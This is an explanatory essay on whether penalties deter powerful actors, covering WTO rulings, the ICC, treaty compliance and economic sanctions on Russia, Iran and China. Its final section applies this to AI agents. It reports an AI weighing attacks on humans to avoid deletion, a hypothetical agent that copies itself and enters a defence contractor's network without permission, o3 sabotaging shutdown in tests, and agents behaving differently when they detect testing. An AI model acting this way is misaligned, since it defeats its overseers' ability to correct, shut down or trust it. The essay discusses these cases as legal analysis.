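The World Trade Organization (WTO) cannot force a government to remove an illegal trade barrier. If the government keeps the barrier after a ruling, the WTO can authorise the injured country to raise its own tariffs by enough to do equivalent harm. William Davey, a former head of the WTO's legal division, estimated that losing governments had complied in about four-fifths of cases.

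Retaliation is worth much more to a large economy than to a small one. Suppose a product sells for $100 on the world market and an importing country adds a 20% tariff. If the country buys a third of the world's supply, exporters can't easily sell that much elsewhere, so they might cut their price to $92. Buyers then pay $110.40, of which the government collects $18.40, and the exporters lose $8 on each item. If the country is tiny, exporters can sell elsewhere for $100, so its buyers pay the full $120 and the exporters lose almost nothing.

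In 2003 the WTO ruled against President George W. Bush's tariffs on steel. The EU had prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, including orange juice from Florida, a state that Bush needed to win in 2004. He lifted the steel tariffs within a month. By then they had been in force for 21 months, and the United States owed nothing for that period, because WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. A government can therefore break WTO rules for a year or two without penalty, even when its opponent is strong.

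The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators let it retaliate by suspending protection for American copyrights and patents, up to a value of $21 million a year, because taxing American imports would mainly have hurt Antiguans. Antigua has never used that right, and the United States didn't change its law to comply. Brazil, a much larger economy, received a similar right in a dispute over cotton subsidies and threatened to use it. The United States kept most of the subsidies but agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year to help Brazilian cotton farmers.

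Since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases, because the United States has blocked appointments. Any government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing, unless the two sides have agreed on another way to handle appeals. This hurts small economies more, because large ones can still retaliate without the WTO's permission.

### The International Criminal Court

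The International Criminal Court (ICC), which opened in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can send a president to prison, so the punishment falls on the official instead of taxpayers. But it depends on governments to make arrests. Mongolia, an ICC member, hosted Russian President Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025, after he left office and fell out with his successor. The court has a better chance of trying leaders whose own state no longer protects them.

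In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) tested whether the court deters governments from killing civilians. They studied 101 countries that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and counted the civilians whom government forces deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011. After controlling for factors such as current civil war and type of government, they estimated that governments that had joined the court killed 47% fewer civilians than they would have otherwise. Killings also fell when the court's prosecutor was more active around the world, with one more investigation, examination or set of warrants a year associated with a 43% fall.

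A government that has already decided to stop killing civilians may be more willing to join the International Criminal Court. Jo and Simmons tried to account for this by comparing similar countries and controlling for signs that a government favoured peace or justice, such as earlier trials and truth commissions. Their results held up, but statistical controls can't detect a decision that a government made privately. The data are also thin, since government forces killed civilians on this scale in only about one in ten of the country-years.

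Jo and Simmons originally found that membership in the court had no effect on killings by rebels. After another researcher discovered duplicate entries in the rebel data, they published a correction in which membership was associated with roughly 70% more of these killings (Jo and Simmons, 2017). The findings for governments didn't change. Dancy (2024) notes that some scholars think the court deters atrocities, some think it can't, and others think it increases violence.

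Jo and Simmons think fear of prison explains only part of the result. They also expect a government to worry about losing foreign aid, or support at home, if the International Criminal Court accuses it of crimes. In their data, more aid and growth in the number of human-rights groups were each associated with fewer killings mainly in countries that had joined the court. This suggests the court has most influence over governments that need others' approval. It hasn't had much chance to influence the United States, China, Russia or India, none of which is a member.

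The United States has gone further and tried to disable the International Criminal Court (ICC). The ICC claims jurisdiction over crimes on its members' territory even when the suspects come from countries that haven't joined. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. In February 2025 President Trump signed the order *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (The White House, 2025). By August 2026 his administration had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another member of the prosecution staff, according to ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*. The State Department had announced in July that it would "systematically disable" the court's "ability to operate" (Euronews, *ICC hits back after US announces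 fresh sanctions on senior court figures*, 2026).

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the whole International Criminal Court on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle it "piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). The listing bars Americans from dealing with the court without a licence, and violations carry up to 20 years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), a campaign group that is suing the administration. Three of the sanctioned judges are also suing (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

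A temporary licence lets existing dealings continue until 7 April 2027. The State Department presented the licence as giving member states time to address its concerns, according to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). Washington wants the International Criminal Court to try only nationals of the court's member states. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that diplomats thought the 125 members were unlikely to agree on reforms at their meeting in early December. But several said privately that the members could clarify the court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states.

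The EU could order its companies to ignore the American sanctions, but DAWN noted in October that it hadn't done so. Even if it did, European banks might fear losing access to the American financial system more than breaking EU law. The court can prosecute people who intimidate its officials and imprison them for up to five years, but it would need a government willing to arrest them.

The American campaign against the court suggests that the threat of prosecution matters, since a government has little reason to attack a court whose warrants it considers harmless. But a state that can cut off the court's bank accounts can try to remove the threat instead of changing its conduct.

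### What high compliance can hide

Most governments keep most of their treaty promises. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept this but reject the conclusion some scholars draw from it, that enforcement hardly matters. They point to a selection effect, in which governments write the treaties they later have to obey and often promise little more than they would have done anyway.

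If a treaty requires ten countries to cut a pollutant by 2% when each already planned to do so, every country complies and the treaty achieves nothing. Suppose a second treaty requires cuts of 20%, and five countries make them while the others cut by 2% as planned. Compliance is half as high, but the average cut is 11%. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deeper the more it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give governments more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger penalties. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that deep ones would work without enforcement.

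Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had argued the opposing case in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They held that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of money and skilled staff, and that negotiation and practical help fix these problems better than punishment does. Downs calls this the managerial school in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Other scholars argue that governments comply to protect their reputation as reliable partners, or because officials come to regard a rule as right. Such motives could make a government keep even a burdensome promise, but they are hard to distinguish from self-interest.

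Researchers have used a rule of the International Monetary Fund, under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, to test whether such promises change what governments do or are made mostly by governments that would have complied anyway. Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had made the promise were much less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that most of those countries had already met the standard before they signed, and that the promise had far less effect once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a comparison of similar countries that again found a clear effect. The disagreement is about how well researchers can correct for governments' unrecorded intentions, which is also the main doubt about Jo and Simmons's results.

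Domestic courts can make a treaty harder to ignore, because defying its own judges usually does a government more political harm than defying judges in The Hague. But they don't always enforce international rulings. In 2004, after Mexico sued, the ICJ told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans because police hadn't told them of their right to contact their consulate. President Bush told state courts to comply, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that neither the ICJ's judgment nor his instruction bound Texas, which executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of another of the men in 2004, partly because of the ICJ's ruling.

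Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) found that human-rights treaties made the most difference in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where campaigners and lawyers had both a reason to use them and some chance of winning. It found little effect in stable dictatorships, where few people could safely take the government to court.

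## Economic sanctions between states

A government can impose sanctions on another state without a court's approval, even if it can't win a case against that state. States of very different strength have sanctioned one another for a century, so sanctions are the most direct test of whether penalties are less effective against more powerful targets.

Most sanctions come too late to deter the act that provoked them. They are meant to make the target reverse it, which is often harder than deterring it because a government that backs down in public looks weak.

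### Conceding, enduring, evading and retaliating

A government threatened with sanctions can concede, endure the loss, evade the sanctions by finding other trading partners or disguising its trade, or retaliate with restrictions of its own. Retaliation adds to the losses of the sanctioning state, whose companies would already lose customers and suppliers because of the sanctions.

In an invented example, a government threatens sanctions that would cost the target $8 billion and itself $2 billion. A concession would be worth $6 billion to the government. If the target refuses, the government imposes the sanctions because it values its reputation for carrying out threats at $3 billion, more than the sanctions would cost it. The government makes the same threat in 100 disputes. The target has $5 billion at stake in half the disputes and $10 billion in the other half, and the government can't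 tell which is which.

Suppose states threaten sanctions in 100 disputes, and the sanctions would cost each target $8 billion. In 50 disputes, the target has only $5 billion at stake, so it concedes. In the other 50, the target refuses and suffers the sanctions. Because of this selection effect, a researcher who studies only the sanctions imposed will find 50 failures and miss the 50 disputes in which the threat worked.

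| Situation | Cost to target | Cost to sanctioning state | Targets with $5 billion at stake | Targets with $10 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | $8 billion | $2 billion | Concede | Refuse and suffer sanctions |
| Target finds other buyers | $4 billion | $2 billion | Refuse and suffer sanctions | Refuse and suffer sanctions |
| Target can retaliate | $8 billion | $4 billion | Refuse, and no sanctions follow | Refuse, and no sanctions follow |

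The original threat is worth making because it brings the government an average of $3.5 billion per dispute. If targets can find other buyers, the government still imposes sanctions to protect its reputation, but no target concedes. If targets can retaliate, imposing sanctions costs the government more than its reputation is worth. Targets know it would back down, so it does better not to threaten them.

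Researchers can therefore count sanctions that fail because the target evades them. When fear of retaliation keeps a government from imposing sanctions, nothing seems to happen, so the strongest targets may hardly appear in the data. The example leaves out targets that concede only after sanctions have hurt them for a while, which happens when governments misjudge each other's costs or resolve.

### How often sanctions succeed

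The best-known estimate is that economic sanctions succeed about one time in three. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 disputes between 1914 and 2000, which they divided into 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Seventy observations, or 34%, met this threshold.

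A score of 9 can mean that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the state partly achieved. A state could also get everything it wanted and still score only 8, which counts as a failure, if the sanctions played a minor part. Success also depended on the demand. About half of the attempts to win something modest, such as a prisoner's release, succeeded, compared with 31% of attempts to change a regime and 21% of attempts to stop a minor military adventure.

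The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions were threatened or imposed before it conceded, and no other explanation was more credible. He attributed 18 of the 40 outcomes to force. India, for example, sanctioned the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948, but its army then conquered it in four days. He found no real concession in another eight cases, classified six as trade disputes, and considered three impossible to judge.

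Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of 4%. But Pape re-examined only the cases already counted as successes, so his review could lower the rate but not raise it. He also asked a narrower question, whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues counted sanctions that helped alongside other pressure. Baldwin, a political scientist whose broader definition Pape had rejected, explored the possibility that the two sides were talking about different things.

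Neither count included many threats, but *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. The success rate for these cases can double depending on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success and whether cases with no known outcome count as failures.

| Definition of success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
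|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, fully or partly | 27% | 38% |
| Target gave in or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 41% | 56% |

By the broader definition, 576 cases succeeded, 262 of them before any sanctions began. A list of imposed sanctions therefore misses many of the cases where pressure worked. Imposed sanctions alone succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37%. Including threats raises the success rate only to 41%, because many threats also failed.

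Even this dataset leaves out governments that behaved well because they expected sanctions, and so were never threatened. Nearly half of its cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape would exclude, and a concession over beef imports is little evidence of whether a government would give up a war.

A group of trade economists maintains the more recent Global Sanctions Data Base. *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4* contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022) reported that, in an earlier release, the economists found that sanctions at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and completely achieved about 35%. Those judgements rest largely on official statements, and governments that impose sanctions have an interest in calling them successful. In *The global sanctions data base*, Felbermayr, Yalcin and colleagues found that the success rate rose until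 1995 and then fell.

### Whether stronger targets resist better

Hufbauer and colleagues found that about a third of sanctions succeeded, whether or not the sanctioning state's economy was more than ten times as large as the target's. The gap was that large in 80% of cases. If power protected targets, sanctions should have failed more often when the gap was smaller.

The smaller-gap group contains only about 40 cases, though, so its true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 50%. States also choose their targets, and they seldom sanction a country near their own size unless they control something it badly needs. In the early 1990s, for instance, China got France to stop selling arms to Taiwan with an economy only a third the size of France's. The results show that strong targets can be vulnerable, but not what would happen if states sanctioned them as readily as weak ones.

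*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested whether relative power helps explain the success of sanctions, using an earlier version of the data that includes threats. Researchers had proposed 18 factors that might explain success, but their results often changed depending on which factors they put in the same statistical model. Bapat and colleagues therefore ran all 262,143 possible combinations of factors. The table compares their results with those of Hufbauer and colleagues.

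| Factor | Hufbauer and colleagues | Bapat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size or power | No clear effect | No systematic effect |
| Cost to the target | 3.3% of GNP in successes, 1.6% in failures | Higher costs go with success in every model |
| Target's trade with the sanctioning state | 33% of its trade in successes, 29% in failures | More dependence goes with success, but significantly in only about half the models |
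| Type of government | Success against 47% of democracies and 28% of autocracies | Less success against democracies, but significant in only about half the models |
| Help from another major power | Present in 11% of successes and 23% of failures | Not tested |

The cost to the target is the most consistent predictor of whether sanctions succeed, as the basic condition for deterrence would suggest. Power most likely matters through this cost, because the same loss hurts a larger economy less. Losing $10 billion a year would take 10% of the income of a country with a $100 billion economy, but only 0.5% for a country with a $2 trillion economy. However, the researchers who rated costs as minor, major or severe worked from summaries of whole cases, so knowing that a target gave in may have led them to rate its costs higher.

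A target's trade dependence on the sanctioning state matters less to the success of sanctions than one might expect. Bapat and colleagues found that it predicted success once sanctions were in force, but not when they were only threatened. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the sanctioning state's share of the target's trade differed little between successes and failures overall, but differed more for the most ambitious goals. When the aim was to weaken the target's military, that share was 37% in successes and 21% in failures.

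Findings conflict on whether democracies give in to sanctions more readily than dictatorships. Elected leaders may give in sooner because sanctions hurt voters, while a dictator can shift the harm to people without influence. But voters can reward a leader for defying foreigners, and Pape thinks nationalism makes most modern states willing to endure considerable hardship. The datasets also differ, since one includes many trade disputes and the other has hardly any. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) reanalysed the earlier Hufbauer data and found that most of the relationships behind the policy advice based on it were statistically insignificant, so the percentages in the table deserve caution.

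Other trading partners make a larger difference. According to Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions succeeded about 20% of the time when another major power helped the target and 38% of the time when none did. After Stalin cut off Yugoslavia in 1948, Western countries sent so much aid that Yugoslavia had a net gain of about 2.5% of its GNP a year. Major powers probably also choose to help the targets most determined to resist, so the gap would overstate the effect of their help.

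### Russia since 2022

Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions for months before it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days before the invasion, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, said the sanctions were meant as a deterrent. A month after the invasion, President Joe Biden said that sanctions "never deter". The threat had clearly failed, but its failure alone doesn't show whether Vladimir Putin thought the penalty too small or doubted that it would come.

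Putin had reason to doubt that the West would respond to an invasion of Ukraine in 2022 with severe, lasting sanctions. Western sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 had been mild, and Europe still bought about 40% of its imported gas from Russia. He also seems to have expected a quick victory, which would have given the West less reason to keep up expensive sanctions.

The sanctions that followed were far heavier than those of 2014. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, banned exports of advanced technology and later stopped buying most Russian oil. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, helped by heavy military spending. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025.

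Growth figures can hide much of the damage, because a tank built and then destroyed in Ukraine counts as output but makes nobody richer. FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports a much higher estimate from Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's financial services commissioner, who told the European Parliament that sanctions had cost Russia more than €1 trillion that it could have spent on the war. That would be roughly a tenth of Russia's output since the invasion, or about three times the average cost in Hufbauer and colleagues' successful cases. The two figures measure different things, and Albuquerque was defending the policy. But even if the true figure is half hers, Russia has endured losses that would have been enough to make many smaller targets change their policies.

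The effect appears smaller in trade data. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, who compiled the fourth release of the Global Sanctions Data Base, found that sanctions reduced trade between Russia and the countries imposing them by a relatively small amount on average. They add that falling trade costs may offset the damage and could leave Russia with a net benefit.

Russia evades the oil sanctions mainly by selling to countries that haven't joined them, above all China and India. It moves much of the oil in a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and insurers outside the West. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from the Ukrainian research centre KSE Institute, puts Russia's seaborne exports of oil and oil products at about 5.4 million barrels a day. Banned Western electronics reach Russia through traders in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey and Central Asia.

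The EU has responded by targeting those who help Russia evade sanctions. By November 2026 it had barred more than 690 shadow-fleet ships from its ports. That month it sanctioned another 113 people and organisations, almost 50 of them Russian banks and financial institutions (The Brussels Times, *EU targets Russian banks, energy firms, offshore traders in new sanctions*, 2026). The list also includes companies in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman that buy Russian oil products (FleetLeaks, *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues, Shadow Fleet*), but traders can set up new companies far faster than 27 governments can agree to sanction them.

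Despite sanctions, Russia's energy income reached €754 million a day, the most since December 2022, according to Wickenden (2026) in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*. High prices explain a good part of that. KSE Institute's *Russia Chartbook* (2026) attributes the surge in oil revenue to a price spike, and notes that the government's budget still slipped into a slight deficit. Russia would probably have earned more without sanctions, since buyers have often demanded a discount for the risk.

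The EU has also found it hard to stop buying Russian fossil fuels. In September 2026 it overtook Turkey to become their third-largest importer, according to Wickenden's analysis. A coalition that included China and India could hurt Russia much more. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), which models the oil sanctions of 2022, finds that a coalition with a large share of world demand can achieve what no member could alone. But the largest remaining buyers gain from staying out, because they get Russian oil at a discount.

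Sanctions did not deter the invasion and have not ended the war. They may still have left Russia with fewer weapons than it would otherwise have had, but Pape would call that economic warfare and count it separately.

### Iran

Sanctions on Iran plausibly succeeded, but the case also shows what can undo such a success. In 2012 the United States and the EU sharply tightened sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme, and its oil exports roughly halved. The next year Iranians elected a president who had promised to get sanctions lifted. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran shipped out almost all of its enriched uranium and accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief.

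President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90% used in weapons.

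The second round of sanctions did serious economic damage but moved Iran's policy in the wrong direction. One likely reason is that a target gains nothing by conceding unless it believes that doing so will spare it from sanctions. In the invented example, a government with $5 billion at stake would also refuse to concede if it expected to lose $8 billion either way.

Iran also found a buyer for its oil in China. By 2024 its exports had recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day, and about nine-tenths went there, mostly at a discount. The United States had little trade of its own left to withhold, as Hufbauer and colleagues pointed out in 2007, because its sanctions had already ended almost all commerce between the two countries.

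In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 agreement that let them bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. The sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China called the move invalid. Because China was buying most of Iran's oil, the UN's renewed backing for sanctions added less pressure than it had in 2012.

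On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. By then Iran had been under some form of sanctions for most of the Islamic Republic's existence. Hufbauer and colleagues observed that governments often impose sanctions as a first step towards force, and that sanctions rarely work on their own when the target's security is at stake. The war also makes it harder to judge whether the sanctions worked. Under Pape's rule, any concession Iran makes soon after a military attack counts as evidence that force worked, even if years of lost oil income made Iran more willing to settle.

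### When the target hits back

In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Mertens calculates that 21% of the sanctions in Morgan and colleagues' data came from states or coalitions weaker than their target. Mertens argues that these states run a higher risk of retaliation and can reduce it by first winning the support of an international organisation. In 2018, Saudi Arabia froze new trade with Canada over criticism of the Saudi human-rights record. Two regional organisations backed Saudi Arabia, and Canada, which had twice the GDP, didn't retaliate.

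Recorded retaliation is uncommon. In Mertens's main sample, targets imposed their own sanctions within a year only 73 times. But a state that fears retaliation may never impose the first sanctions, so this count understates how much the fear matters.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as retaliation. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses the word only for a response to economic coercion. Under that definition, the West's sanctions on Russia were initial coercion rather than retaliation, because they responded to an invasion. Russia's cuts in gas deliveries to Europe in 2022 would count as retaliation. They drove European gas prices to record levels, but Europe found other suppliers and kept its sanctions, and Russia lost most of its gas sales to Europe, its best market.

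China did better with rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145%. China answered with tariffs of up to 125% and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers ran short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. In May each side cut its new tariffs by 115 percentage points.

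The dispute escalated again that autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted firms to companies at least half owned by them, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both governments suspended their latest restrictions for a year, though China kept its April licensing requirements.

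The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1% of its GDP, but the shortage did damage because factories couldn't run without them. A country's power to retaliate depends less on the size of its economy than on whether it controls something that others can't quickly replace. That control fades because shortages encourage buyers to open mines and refineries elsewhere.

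The United States suspended a month-old restriction that it had justified on grounds of national security. Few targets in the sanctions datasets could have made it do that. But China didn't win outright, since most of the American tariffs on its goods remained and it also gave up its October rules. Trump had other reasons to settle too, including falling share prices and farmers who had lost their Chinese customers.

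## What the record of firms and states says about AI agents

Legal scholars and AI researchers use this record to argue about AI agents, programs that pursue goals and act with little human supervision. An agent could break the law while booking travel, writing software or trading shares. If fines and lawsuits have restrained companies and governments far stronger than any individual, they might restrain AI agents too. The analogy holds only if AI agents have, or could acquire, the features that make penalties work on companies and governments.

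### Who makes the comparison, and why

Kolt uses the comparison mainly as a warning. Judges developed tests such as the "reasonable person" and the "guilty mind" for human beings, and have struggled to apply them to companies and governments. He expects similar trouble with AI agents and gives three reasons why penalties may not deter them. Developers may refuse to build in penalties that would cost them business. People may be unable to switch off an agent more capable than they are. An agent's motives may also differ so much from a person's or a company's that the threat of a penalty has no effect.

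Arbel, Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. Victims could sue it, and a court could take its money, leaving the agents with less to spend on their goals. The argument assumes only that agents choose differently when the consequences of their options change, not that they are conscious or feel fear.

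In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein ask what an AI system has to lose by breaking the law. Its owner can delete or retrain it at any time, and has good reason to if the system pursues goals that nobody intended. If the system expects to be deleted or retrained whatever it does, a legal penalty gives it no further reason to obey. Iran's government had a similar reason to resist after the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2018 even though it had kept to the nuclear limits.

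In a game that illustrates the problem, humans and a capable AI system each choose whether to attack. For humans, attacking includes deleting or retraining the system. The numbers measure how well each side achieves its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

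Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Giving the AI system a right not to be deleted may not solve this. Suppose humans still make it work for them but must leave it an amount t. It will obey only if t is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. Humans will prefer this to leaving the system alone only if 5,000 − t is more than 3,000. A t of 1,500 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no value of t would meet both.

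Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have. If AI systems and people could trade for years, both would have future income to lose. Cooperation becomes a stable outcome if the gains from trade are large enough, but mutual attack remains stable too, so each side still has to trust the other. The numbers in the model are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. The model illustrates how rights could help if humans and AI systems are in this kind of conflict, but it isn't evidence that they are.

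Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, draws a different lesson from company law, that liability for harm done by AI should stay with people and companies. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car had that status, its manufacturer could argue that the car should compensate the victim, even if the car owned nothing. People could hide behind "synthetic fronts", much as owners already hide behind subsidiaries. He would also impose strict duties of oversight and require people and companies to show that they can pay for any harm.

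### Objections to the analogy

Companies are poor models of a highly intelligent machine because they seldom outthink their best employees. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. It could have picked its strongest player, but would probably still have lost to the world champion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on speed, combining many minds, and quality of thought. AISafety.info places companies closest to the second kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing human group. Companies fall short on speed, since no workforce could write an operating system in a minute, and on quality of thought, since ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

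Hiring more people does little to improve a company's best idea. Suppose each person has one idea, and the ideas score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 15. The best idea from 100 people will score about 138 on average, and the best from 1,000 people about 149. Ten times the staff adds 11 points, and the company gains them only if its managers recognise the best idea.

These objections apply less to today's agents than to Arbital's hypothetical system, which pursues one goal by any means and can improve its own design. They also concern intelligence, whereas deterrence depends on what an actor can lose and how likely it is to lose it. However intelligent a company or program is, a court can fine it only if it has assets within reach, and a program may have none.

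### People who can go to prison

A company's managers can go to prison, and American officials credit that threat with much of their success against price-fixing. Arbital notes that an executive may pass up company profits for fear of personal liability. An AI agent has no body, so it cannot be imprisoned under any law.

A government can still punish the people and companies behind an agent. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models.

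Arbel and colleagues argue that human liability won't be enough. If a Wal-Mart employee commits murder at work, the law punishes the employee rather than Wal-Mart, because the company often couldn't have foreseen or prevented it. An agent's owner may be equally unable to predict what it will do, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. This is a good argument against relying only on liability based on blame. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm its agents did, foreseeable or not, would have more reason to test them and to hold back the dangerous ones. Blycha and colleagues consider such strict liability an open legal question and worry that it would discourage companies from using agents if they couldn't manage or insure the risk.

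Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that agents respond to penalties. In it, language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. A model can evidently recognize that a fine makes an option worse. But as with the questionnaires about price-fixing, nobody loses anything. Kolt adds that AI agents often detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

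### Assets within a court's reach

By default an AI agent owns nothing, so it is judgment-proof. An A-corp would give it access to assets that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues think the threat of seizure would deter agents with almost any goal, because almost every goal requires resources. Computing power matters most, since an agent can't run without it.

An A-corp could still ignore any liability beyond what it owned, a weakness Shavell identified in companies with few assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the human owners, though courts could make the owners pay if they had left the A-corp with too little money or used it for fraud. American subsidiaries' plants polluted more after the *Bestfoods* ruling protected their parent companies, so some owners would probably put risky work into poorly funded A-corps. A minimum-asset rule, like the bond Texas requires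 from oil producers, would limit this practice.

Owners could also weaken the penalty's effect on agents. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it, as the Sacklers took money out of Purdue, though they think the owner of a successful A-corp might let its agents spend some of the profit as they chose. Or an owner could top up the A-corp after each fine, much as companies reimburse managers. An agent that never expected to control the money loses little when a court takes it, unless its goal is the A-corp's own success. The fine would therefore have the least effect on agents whose goals differ from their owner's, which are the ones that most need deterring.

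An agent that exists for one short task is even harder to threaten because, like the owner of a ship on its last voyage, it has no future business to protect.

### A stable identity

A company keeps the same legal identity while its staff come and go, so a court knows whom to fine. AI agents have no such identity by default. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an AI assistant to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and launches helper agents. One of these agents connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, the helpers no longer exist and nobody can tell which agent made the decision.

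Punishing the wrong agent may deter nobody. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't stop her. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. To deter copies of an AI model, a court would need to know which of these cases applies.

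In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues discuss, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the instructions included a warning that no other copy of them existed, which suggests that they gave some weight to the survival of copies. But o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", so its behaviour may depend more on wording than on any stable concern about survival.

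The A-corp avoids the question by attaching liability to a digital key. An agent could act for the A-corp only with that key or with a limited permission based on it, such as being allowed to spend up to $100. A public registry would link each A-corp to its human owners. The agents holding the key would have good reason to share it only with agents whose goals they trusted. A-corps whose key holders chose badly would lose their money and fail, so the survivors should each come to behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

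That last step is a prediction about a kind of company that doesn't yet exist. Ordinary companies have the same incentive to control their staff, and some middle managers still break the law to meet their own targets. A badly run A-corp also goes out of business only after it has lost its money, possibly by harming someone.

Blycha and colleagues make the more modest proposal of registering each agent as a legal object tied to a responsible person or company. Existing technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent. Registration would help claimants identify whom to sue, but the penalty would still fall on humans, as Chesterman prefers.

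### Dependence on courts and markets

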